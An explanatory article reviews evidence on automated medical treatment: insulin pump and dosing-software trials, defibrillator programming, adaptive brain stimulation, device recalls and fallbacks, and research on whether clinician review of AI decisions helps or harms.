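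A randomised trial of Control-IQ+ shows how much a control group can matter. The trial, described in the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, had 319 patients, two thirds of whom used the system for 13 weeks. The rest kept their own injections or pump and used a continuous glucose sensor. HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with automation and from 8.1% to 7.8% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.8). Without a control group, the device would have appeared to lower HbA1c by 0.9 points.

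In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range, or more than five hours a day. The gain was smaller in the 319-patient trial, where time in range rose by 16 points in the automated group (from 48% to 64%) before subtracting any change among the controls.

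Differences in the comparison groups may explain part of the gap. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, tested a system that needs no meal doses in a crossover trial, in which each patient tries both treatments. Patients couldn't see their sensor readings during the control period, so the trial measured the combined benefit of the algorithm and the visible sensor. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, warn that the type 2 studies are few and often small. The benefit in type 2 diabetes seems real, but 22 points is probably too much to expect from automation alone.

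### Defibrillators and the MADIT-RIT trial

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that implantable defibrillators lower the overall death rate, mostly by preventing sudden cardiac death. There is no time for a cardiologist to approve each shock, so without a device that acts alone, patients usually would not be treated in time.

The size of the benefit depends on who gets the implant. The DANISH trial suggested that a preventive defibrillator did little to improve survival in patients whose heart muscle disease was not caused by blocked arteries. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* argues that this does not mean the device has no benefit, because younger patients with the same disease still often needed its treatment.

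The main harm from the device's decisions is the inappropriate shock, one delivered when the patient has no life-threatening rhythm. These shocks hurt and frighten people, and can themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that in an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from the upper chambers accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks. The shocks were also associated with a doubled risk of death, although this may be because patients who develop atrial fibrillation are sicker.

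For a long time, doctors accepted these shocks as the price of speed. They believed that a defibrillator had to react quickly, and at fairly low heart rates, to prevent sudden death. MADIT-RIT (2012) tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients with defibrillators to three kinds of settings:

- *Conventional.* The device treated fast rhythms relatively early.
- *High-rate.* It treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds.
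- *Delayed.* It waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute, and 12 seconds at 200 to 249.

AbuBaha and colleagues report that about 20% of the patients with conventional settings received at least one inappropriate treatment (a shock or a burst of pacing), against roughly 4% in the other two groups. Patients with the high-rate settings died from any cause at less than half the rate of patients with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.45).

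The cautious settings also reduced appropriate treatments without harming patients, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular tachycardias would have stopped by themselves. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results "hypothesis generating" and raises the possibility that pacing, which doctors had considered the gentle option, does some harm. The reduction in deaths is therefore less certain than the reduction in needless treatment, and its cause is even less certain. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

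AbuBaha and colleagues also report on ADVANCE III, which compared the standard count of fast heartbeats with the longer one in 1,902 patients. The longer count cut inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, with no increase in deaths.

In both trials, much the same technology made better or worse decisions depending on the settings chosen in advance. When a defibrillator with conventional settings treated a rhythm that would have stopped after ten more seconds, it was correctly following a rule that doctors had chosen for good reasons but that turned out to be too aggressive.

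Clinician review of each decision would have caught only some of these errors. A cardiologist looking at the recording could often have recognised atrial fibrillation and withheld the shock. But she would probably have approved treatment for a real ventricular tachycardia, because she shared the belief behind the settings. Researchers had to compare whole sets of rules across many patients to find that mistake.

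In an editorial quoted in Stuart's *AHA*, a conference report for *Cardiovascular Business*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He acknowledged that defibrillators set this cautiously would systematically miss some important rhythms, but judged that patients would still be better off overall.

Inappropriate shocks are now much less common. With modern programming, about 7% of patients receive one within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. Even with this restrictive setting, 2% of patients received inappropriate treatment each year, compared with 3.5% who received appropriate treatment.

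These rates don't describe everyone who has a defibrillator. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, many patients have devices that were programmed before the newer evidence appeared.

### Adaptive brain stimulation

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports on ADAPT-PD, the main trial of adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Its 68 patients were already doing well on constant stimulation. The trial tested two adaptive modes, one with a single threshold for brain activity and one with two. Patients who could tolerate both modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which one they were using. They could then stay on their preferred mode for another ten months.

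Patients kept diaries of their "on-time", the hours when their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. A patient met the goal if adaptive stimulation reduced on-time by less than two hours a day compared with constant stimulation, and the trial would succeed if at least half the patients met it. The goal was met by 91% of patients in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode. But a patient who lost 90 minutes of on-time every day would still have met it, and the researchers chose the two-hour limit post hoc.

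Those percentages leave out 23 of the 68 people who enrolled (33.8%), according to the review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. These people couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation, or their brain signals were too poor to guide it. Only 30 people tolerated both modes. Adaptive stimulation was better than constant stimulation for about 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the mode, and doctors can't yet reliably predict who will benefit.

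All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved while clinicians were still setting up and adjusting the device, and no serious device-related events occurred during the longer follow-up. The single-threshold mode used 15% less electrical energy than constant stimulation. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 43 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation.

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a smaller study with similar results, followed eight patients through two weeks each of adaptive and constant stimulation. As a group, they reported better overall well-being on adaptive stimulation, and six kept it, but only three showed a clear individual improvement. All eight knew which kind they were getting, which could have influenced how they said they felt. Adaptive stimulation looks like a reasonable option for some patients, but there is little evidence so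 far that it should replace constant stimulation for most.

### Dosing software at home

The best-known trial of software that tells patients how much insulin to take is reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). (Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive.) The trial recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes from four primary care clinics at Stanford. For eight weeks, 16 of them talked each day to an Amazon smart speaker, which asked about their fasting glucose and insulin use and then told them what dose to take. The other 16 had their usual care and a speaker that reminded them to fill in a log.

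| Outcome at eight weeks | Voice system | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of non-severe low glucose | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low glucose | 0 | 0 |

The usual-care figure is "more than 56 days" because fewer than half of that group reached the optimal dose before the trial ended. The voice system raised doses more often without causing noticeably more low blood sugar, and it reduced the dose after each of the 11 episodes.

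As with UpDoc, each patient's clinician chose the protocol in advance, and the software applied it by fixed rules, which in this case were based on professional guidelines. Clinicians could follow the data in real time. They stepped in once for 4 of the 16 patients, mostly to change a goal or a maximum dose.

The system's main advantage was probably that it was available every day. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional an average of only 1.3 times during the eight weeks, and those visits were the usual-care group's main chance to have a dose changed.

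More sophisticated dosing software does not always help. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of ABC4D, which learns from earlier cases to personalise mealtime doses for people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin. In an analysis of 33 participants, ABC4D did no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Participants accepted 79% of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's, so the trial doesn't show how well ABC4D's doses would have worked if people had always taken them.

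### What the trials leave out

Small trials can miss rare harms. If a harm affects a proportion p of patients over the course of a trial, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3 ÷ n. None of the 112 closed-loop patients in the trial by Brown and colleagues had a severe low, but the true risk over six months could still be as high as about 2.7%. For the 16 people who used the voice system, the risk over eight weeks could be as high as about 17% (calculated with the exact formula, since the shortcut is slightly off for such small groups). If a software fault seriously injured one user in a thousand every six months, a group of 112 would have only an 11% chance of including a case in that time, while 100,000 users would have about 100 cases.

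The trial results may not apply to everyone with type 1 diabetes. In the 2019 trial, 79% of patients already used an insulin pump and 70% a glucose sensor, much higher shares than among people with type 1 diabetes generally. About 93% of those who reported their insurance had private cover, and only 7 of the 168 patients started with an HbA1c of 9% or more. The Stanford trial screened 330 people to enrol 32, and participants had to speak English and be able to use the system at home.

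*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports on 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis, a group that trials often leave out. A fully automated system kept their glucose in a target range of about 100 to 180 mg/dL for 53% of the time, compared with 38% on standard treatment. Sicker patients can evidently benefit too, but a trial of 26 people is too small to show much about their rare risks.

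Trial participants also get more support than most patients. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, the pump acted alone from minute to minute, but staff reviewed the device data at four scheduled visits and five phone calls over 26 weeks. The closed-loop group made another 68 unscheduled visits, 28 of them about problems with a device.

**Better human care.** The comparison groups differ in who made the treatment decisions.

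| Trial | Device group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues, type 1 diabetes | Closed-loop pump | Patient, with a pump and sensor |
| Control-IQ+ trial, type 2 diabetes | Closed-loop pump | Patient, with injections or a pump, and a sensor |
| MADIT-RIT | Defibrillator with cautious settings | Defibrillator with conventional settings |
| ADAPT-PD | Stimulator that adjusts its output | Clinician, who fixed the output in advance |
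| Nayak and colleagues | Software following a clinician's protocol | Clinician, mainly at ordinary appointments |

None of these trials had a group in which a clinician reviewed the same device's decisions before they took effect. This hardly matters for insulin pumps and defibrillators, because nobody could approve 288 changes a day or a shock due in five seconds. It matters much more for software that changes a dose every few days. A pharmacist with the same protocol and enough time to phone patients twice a week might have matched the voice system. The software might have done just as well if a nurse had approved each new dose the same day.

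Usual care is still the right comparison for some purposes. Nayak and colleagues note that clinicians typically adjust insulin at appointments three to six months apart, and often fail to raise a dose that is too low. The trial is small, but it is good evidence for using the software with patients who would otherwise wait months for an appointment. It is much weaker evidence for replacing a nurse who already calls patients every week.

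## What happens when the sensor, the connection or the software fails?

A wrong glucose reading can do harm only once a person or a device acts on it. A patient who doses her own insulin may notice that a high reading makes no sense, perhaps because she hasn't eaten or feels shaky, and check it with a finger-prick test. A closed-loop insulin system acts on the same reading within minutes, when she may be asleep and unable to check it.

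In the earlier insulin example, the pump responded to a reading of 200 mg/dL with 1.08 units. If the sensor is wrong and the patient's true glucose is 110, that dose still lowers it by 54, to about 56 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. With a correct reading, the pump would have given no correction dose. The full 1.8 units would have lowered her glucose to 20, so capping the dose at 60% helps, but not enough to keep her safe.

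The same error disables the pump's main protection against low glucose. If the sensor keeps reading 90 too high, the pump receives a value of 146 when her true glucose is 56. Control-IQ+ therefore keeps delivering basal insulin instead of stopping it, and a low-glucose alarm that uses the same sensor stays silent.

### Glucose sensors that read too high or too low

Abbott has recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors for both falsely high and falsely low readings. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports that a small number of sensors gave falsely high readings, which could lead to severe low glucose and, at worst, to seizures, coma or death. At that point, there were two known injuries and no known deaths.

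In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that its internal testing had found some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read too low, and that it had since fixed the manufacturing fault. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States and that all seven of the deaths Abbott had reported occurred in other countries. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue" as of 7 January 2026.

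A death "associated" with a faulty sensor was not necessarily caused by it, because the person wearing it may have died of something else. These counts also can't be turned into a rate of harm, since the 3 million figure covers only American sensors and the deaths happened outside the United States. The FDA did not report how many of the people harmed, if any, were using an automated pump.

The harms that the FDA describes mostly involve human decisions. People who trust a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. So having a person between the reading and the action doesn't guarantee safety. But an automated pump would also withhold insulin in response to falsely low readings, and could do so all night. If true glucose is 160 and the sensor reports a steady 65, a pump with Control-IQ+'s thresholds stops basal insulin and doesn't restart it until the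 readings rise.

Makers can catch some of these errors with plausibility checks, which compare a reading with what the body can do. Glucose rarely changes by more than a few mg/dL a minute. A jump from 110 to 200 mg/dL between two readings five minutes apart, or 18 mg/dL a minute, is almost certainly a fault, and the device should not dose on it. But this check would miss a sensor that has read 90 mg/dL too high since the patient put it on. To catch that error, the system needs a second source of information, such as a finger-prick test. The FDA advises Libre users to do this test when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, but they can't follow that advice while asleep.

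Dose limits reduce the harm when a bad reading passes the checks. In the example, any dose up to 0.8 units would leave the patient at 70 mg/dL or above. But a limit that low would slow the treatment of real high glucose. At a true 300 mg/dL she needs 3.8 units, which would take five hourly doses, the last four hours after the first. Whoever sets the limit has to decide in advance how much delay to accept in exchange for protection against false readings. For heart devices, AbuBaha and colleagues favour control methods that build such limits into the calculation itself, so that it covers only treatments within them.

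### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Some sensors are less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a thin part of the body, such as a fingertip. It overestimates oxygen in some patients with darker skin, partly because skin pigment also absorbs light. As a result, it misses dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients.

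Some hospitals use controllers that adjust a patient's oxygen supply automatically according to the oximeter, for example in the care of premature babies. Suppose the controller aims for a reading of 94%, and the oximeter reads 4 points too high for one patient:

- Reading = true oxygen level + 4
- The controller holds the reading at 94
- True oxygen level = 94 − 4 = 90

A better control algorithm would only hold this patient's reading at 90 more precisely. The alarm has the same error, so if staff set it to sound when the reading falls below 90, it won't sound until her true level falls below 86.

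Automation doesn't create the error in the sensor's reading, since a nurse who adjusts the oxygen by hand sees the same wrong number. But the nurse may notice that the patient is breathless or confused and send a blood sample to the laboratory for a direct measurement. The automatic controller has only the sensor's reading unless someone gives it a second source of information.

Average results can hide an oximeter's errors. If it reads 4 points too high in one patient out of ten and is exactly right in the other nine, the average error is only 0.4 points. Makers therefore need to report accuracy separately for people with different skin tones, and to test the complete loop as well as the sensor. Setting a higher oxygen target for everybody with dark skin is a poor remedy, because the error varies from person to person and too much oxygen can also do harm, including to the eyes of premature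 babies. Comparing the oximeter with a blood sample from the same patient is slower but accounts for that patient's actual error.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that recommended testing pulse oximeters on more people, with a wider range of skin tones, and checking whether accuracy differs across skin tones. The draft concerns the oximeter itself, so a maker could follow it and still not know how an automatic controller would respond to any remaining error.

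### Insulin pumps that stop

Several recent pump recalls involved devices delivering too little insulin. In November 2026, the FDA classified a recall of Tandem Mobi pumps as Class I, its most serious category. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report on the agency's announcement, the pumps could falsely detect a blockage and stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. It asked customers to stop using certain pumps and issued new instructions for the rest.

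The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* covers Tandem's Mobi pumps running any of three software versions. The pumps could wrongly detect a motor problem, stop delivering insulin and stop communicating, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

In both cases a safety check caused the harm. There is good reason to stop a pump when a blockage is real, since insulin can build up behind the blockage and then reach the body all at once. But if the blockage isn't real, stopping the pump causes the insulin shortage that the check is supposed to prevent. Engineers who make a check more sensitive have to count the harm from false alarms as well as the faults it catches.

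Omnipod 5 had the reverse problem, a real fault that could go unnoticed. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* concerns pods, the disposable pumps that users wear on their skin. In the affected pods, a small tear in the tubing could let insulin leak inside the pod. Insulet, the maker, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026. Because some leaks didn't set off an alarm, the FDA told users not to rely only on alarms.

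A leak like this can also make the dosing calculation wrong. In the teaching model from earlier, suppose all 1.08 units leak away and glucose is still 200 an hour later. The software counts 0.8 units as active, although none of it reached the body, and gives 0.6 units instead of 1.08. Makers can use the lack of response as a warning sign, and if glucose stays high after several corrections, the device should alert the user to a possible delivery problem. Omnipod 5 has an alert that may appear in this situation, though by then the patient has gone some time with too little insulin.

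An insulin pump's alarm is useful only if the patient can act on it. At three in the morning, "Delivery problem" helps her much less than an instruction to change the pod and check her glucose. She also has to believe the alarm. If a pump gave one false blockage alarm a week and had one real blockage a year, about 98% of its alarms would be false, and many people would reasonably stop hurrying to answer them. If an alarm goes unanswered, the system should alert someone else, such as a partner or carer, before the lack of insulin becomes dangerous.

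### Lost connections

Keeping the parts of a closed loop connected can take a lot of work. Hansen and Langstrup (2024), in *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease*, interviewed three Danish users of do-it-yourself insulin systems, who had linked a glucose sensor, a phone and a pump through open-source software. Some of these systems need two more gadgets to carry the signals, and all the devices have to stay within range. One user said he spent much less time on his diabetes than before, but users still had to keep the devices connected. Commercial systems usually have fewer parts to maintain, but they also depend on a steady signal from the sensor.

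A device can also malfunction after the signal returns. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in the way version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software handled gaps in sensor data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the software filled in the trend incorrectly, and the pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The record covers only 85 Mobi pumps. Tandem phoned the affected customers and told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately, after which the pump would follow their programmed rates.

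That defect shows why a device should treat a gap in its readings as missing information. Waiting for a few fresh readings before it resumes automatic corrections delays treatment by some minutes, but this is usually better than giving the patient a dose based on a guess.

How much a lost connection matters also depends on where the software runs. UpDoc computes insulin doses on a remote server, so an outage could delay a new instruction. The patient would usually be fine for a day, because her dose changes only every few days. An implanted defibrillator has to decide within seconds, so its software must run on the device. AbuBaha and colleagues describe hybrid designs for heart monitoring in which the local device handles initial detection and a server handles only longer or more complex analyses. This division seems right for anything urgent.

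### A safe fallback depends on the treatment

When a device's data or connection becomes unreliable, the device should enter a safe fallback, a state that protects the patient until somebody fixes the problem. Switching off, the obvious choice for many machines, is often a bad one for medical devices.

An insulin pump can usually return to the basal rate that the patient and her clinician programmed. But if the sensor fails while glucose is falling quickly, that rate may deliver too much insulin, so the pump might need to pause briefly first. A long pause would risk ketoacidosis.

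A defibrillator has no comparable preset treatment. If it switches off, the patient may feel well but have no protection when a dangerous rhythm starts. In 2023, Medtronic recalled 348,616 implanted defibrillators that could deliver a weak shock, or none, when the patient needed one. MedTech Dive reports 28 incidents and 22 injuries, with no deaths. Replacing the device requires another operation, which carries its own risk.

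Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers show how a fallback can itself endanger a patient. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to keep a slow heart beating. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*, these models enter a "Safety Mode" when battery trouble forces the device to restart three times within 48 hours. The limited functions available in this mode did not properly control heart rate and rhythm in some patients. The mode is permanent, so the patient needs a new pacemaker. The FDA says only an office visit or remote monitoring can reveal that the device has entered Safety Mode.

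Boston Scientific had reported 2,557 serious injuries and four deaths as of 18 March 2026, according to Reuters (2026). The FDA's recall record lists the cause as a material or component that did not meet specifications. That explains why devices entered Safety Mode so often, but the mode's design affected what happened next. A basic pacing mode may be enough for someone whose heart needs only occasional help, but it can be dangerous for someone who depends on the pacemaker for every beat.

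The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of device, though the details would vary with the patient.

| Device | If treatment stops | Reasonable fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated insulin pump | Glucose rises over hours | Programmed basal rate and an alarm |
| Automatic oxygen controller | Oxygen may fall within minutes | Last oxygen setting known to be safe and an alarm to staff |
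| Adaptive brain stimulator | Symptoms return | Constant stimulation at a level the clinician has approved |
| Insulin dosing app | Patient gets no new instruction | Last confirmed dose, unless glucose is low or she has symptoms, and a number to call |
| Pacemaker | Heart may pause within seconds | Simple pacing that suits even a fully dependent patient |
| Implantable defibrillator | No effect until a dangerous rhythm starts | Simpler detection rules that still allow a shock; otherwise an urgent alert and an external defibrillator |

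### Updates to devices already in use

Software updates can repair a device without surgery, but they can also introduce faults. On 12 February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of its iPhone app, which lets users view data from the t:slim X2 pump and control some of its functions. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery and could make it shut down early. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports 85,863 affected devices in the United States, with 224 injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024.

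The fault that stopped users' insulin was in an app that many of them would have regarded as a convenience, not in the dosing algorithm. Tandem's first repair didn't fully solve the problem. The company released another version in August and told customers in October to delete and reinstall the app, according to the FDA, which attributes the fault to a "software design change".

Boston Scientific's 2026 software update for its Accolade pacemakers keeps the battery problem from triggering Safety Mode in everyday life. It also fixes two "unintended behaviors" of the previous update, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*. The recall covers more than 1.4 million devices.

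A third case is an October 2025 recall of 122,958 Tandem insulin pumps, listed by PlainRecalls, a site that republishes recall records. When the pumps were paired with one model of sensor, a software defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low glucose.

One faulty release can affect tens of thousands of patients in a few weeks, far more than a single doctor's mistake usually would. Makers can limit the harm by releasing an update to a small group first and watching for trouble, and by keeping a way to restore the previous version. But when an update fixes something dangerous, slower delivery leaves patients at risk for longer. Patients have to visit a clinic to get the new pacemaker software, so a professional is present if something goes wrong, but some patients will wait months for it. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* tells patients to make an appointment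 promptly if they missed the previous update and are at risk of harm from Safety Mode.

Patients and clinicians also need notice of any change that affects how the device behaves. A note that reads "Bug fixes and improvements" is not enough when an update changes a threshold, an alarm or a maximum dose. They need to know what will be different, whether they should check their settings, and what to do if the device behaves strangely. Otherwise a patient who has learned to predict her pump may keep responding to it as she did before the update.

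### Unauthorised access

A device that accepts instructions over a wireless connection could accept them from the wrong person. In 2019, Medtronic recalled some older MiniMed insulin pumps because someone nearby might have been able to connect to them and change their settings. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm to patients. Some people had sought out these pumps because the open connection let them build their own closed-loop system before they could buy one.

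Security can therefore conflict with what patients want and with emergency care. A doctor at another hospital may need to reprogram an implant immediately, so a lock that only the patient's usual clinic can open could be fatal. One reasonable compromise is to allow emergency access only at very close range and to record every use.

If the pump itself enforces a maximum dose that nobody can raise remotely, it limits the harm that an intruder or a faulty sensor could do. An intruder could still cause harm by stopping treatment, so the device also needs a protected off switch and an alert that warns the patient when someone uses it.

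### When the maker stops supporting an implant

Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant called Argus II that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. The company later ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the implant, leaving users without a dependable source of repairs or spare parts.

Argus II didn't choose treatments, but a connected device that does could leave its user in a worse position, because it may need security updates, a working server, compatible sensors and an app that runs on new phones. An insulin pump that loses its sensor supply becomes an ordinary pump, and the patient can replace it. Someone with a brain stimulator needs surgery to replace or remove it, and may not find another company willing to service it.

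Makers should therefore plan for going out of business before they sell such an implant. They could set aside money for continued care and deposit the technical documents with a third party that can release them if the company closes. The implant should also be able to run without the company's servers. An adaptive brain stimulator, for example, would need to be able to deliver constant stimulation that any trained clinic can adjust with equipment that is still available.

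## Does clinician review make automated decisions safer?

Official bodies generally assume that clinician review makes automated decisions safer. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ (2026). Review can catch mistakes, but a clinician can also reject a correct decision, and reviewing takes time that the patient may not have.

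### Errors caught, missed and added

A clinician who reviews a device's decisions can catch errors, but she can also overturn ones that were right. Suppose she catches half of all errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions from a poor device and 1,000 from a good one.

| | Poor device (10% wrong) | Good device (2% wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 20 |
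| Errors she catches | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she misses | 50 | 10 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 95 | 59 |

She slightly improves the poor device and nearly triples the errors of the good one. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the good device gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. If e is the share of the device's decisions that are wrong, c the share of errors she catches and w the share of correct decisions she overturns, then:

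- Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c > (1 − e) × w

With the good device, she would have to overturn fewer than about 1% of correct decisions to do any good.

Some errors do more harm than others, but this arithmetic counts them all equally. A reviewer who stops one fatal overdose but makes forty other doses slightly too cautious has raised the error rate and probably made patients safer.

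Another drawback of clinician review is that it delays treatment. In the Stanford trial of voice-based insulin dosing, the software changed each patient's dose an average of 7.3 times in eight weeks. If every change had taken two days to approve, patients would have spent about two of those weeks waiting for a new dose.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewing clinician would.

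The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of individual results. A g of −0.5 means the combination did worse by half a standard deviation.

| Human-AI combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
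| People alone, where people did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Adding a person helped when people were better at the task and did harm when the AI was better. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both effects with the same interface and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, people must have rejected a correct AI answer four more times than they corrected a wrong one. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

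A hospital can miss the harm if it only compares its doctors with and without AI. Where the AI was better alone, the combination still beat people alone by 0.74, so the hospital would see a large improvement and might conclude that the arrangement worked, although the AI would have done better without the doctors.

The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better than either alone when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Choosing a dose is closer to the first kind of task. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small intensive-care study, is an example of the second. Health professionals rated explanations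 of end-of-life care for medical validity. About 85% of the scores for AI drafts revised by a physician were at least 4, compared with 65% for explanations written by physicians alone and 53% for unrevised AI explanations.

The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They included 420 papers. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded rule-based decision aids, whereas defibrillators and UpDoc's dose calculator run on fixed rules.

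Evidence from medicine is more mixed. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports two findings from a 52-study meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed its work to the other. Clinicians who approve a device's finished decision are usually working in the second way.

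Some studies are too small to settle the question for their own setting. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.45 to 3.44) is consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams. Those studies mainly concerned interpreting diagnostic tests, and few tracked patient outcomes.

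Reviewers might also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and attributes the earlier pessimistic result to insufficient attention to human learning in the experiments. Clinicians need to find out whether their overrides were right in order to learn which ones to stop making.

### The case for removing the reviewer

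Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla draw a much stronger conclusion in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which the medical journal JAMA published in August 2026. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they say, a physician who is there to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills, and think autonomous AI could be ready for some medical work by 2030.

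The most direct evidence on review in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) is a comparison in which GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using the same model reached 76%. Radiology is an exception, according to the article, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

A reviewer who adds no information and often overrides correct decisions will make a very accurate system worse, as the table of 1,000 decisions shows. The general argument is therefore sound if AI is consistently better than clinicians. The dispute is mostly about whether that is true in ordinary care.

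Much of the evidence comes from written cases or actors playing patients. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the JAMA article criticises, accepts that AI will often do better when it has "a curated set of facts", but doubts that patients can supply those facts unaided, because they usually don't know which details matter. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were still worse.

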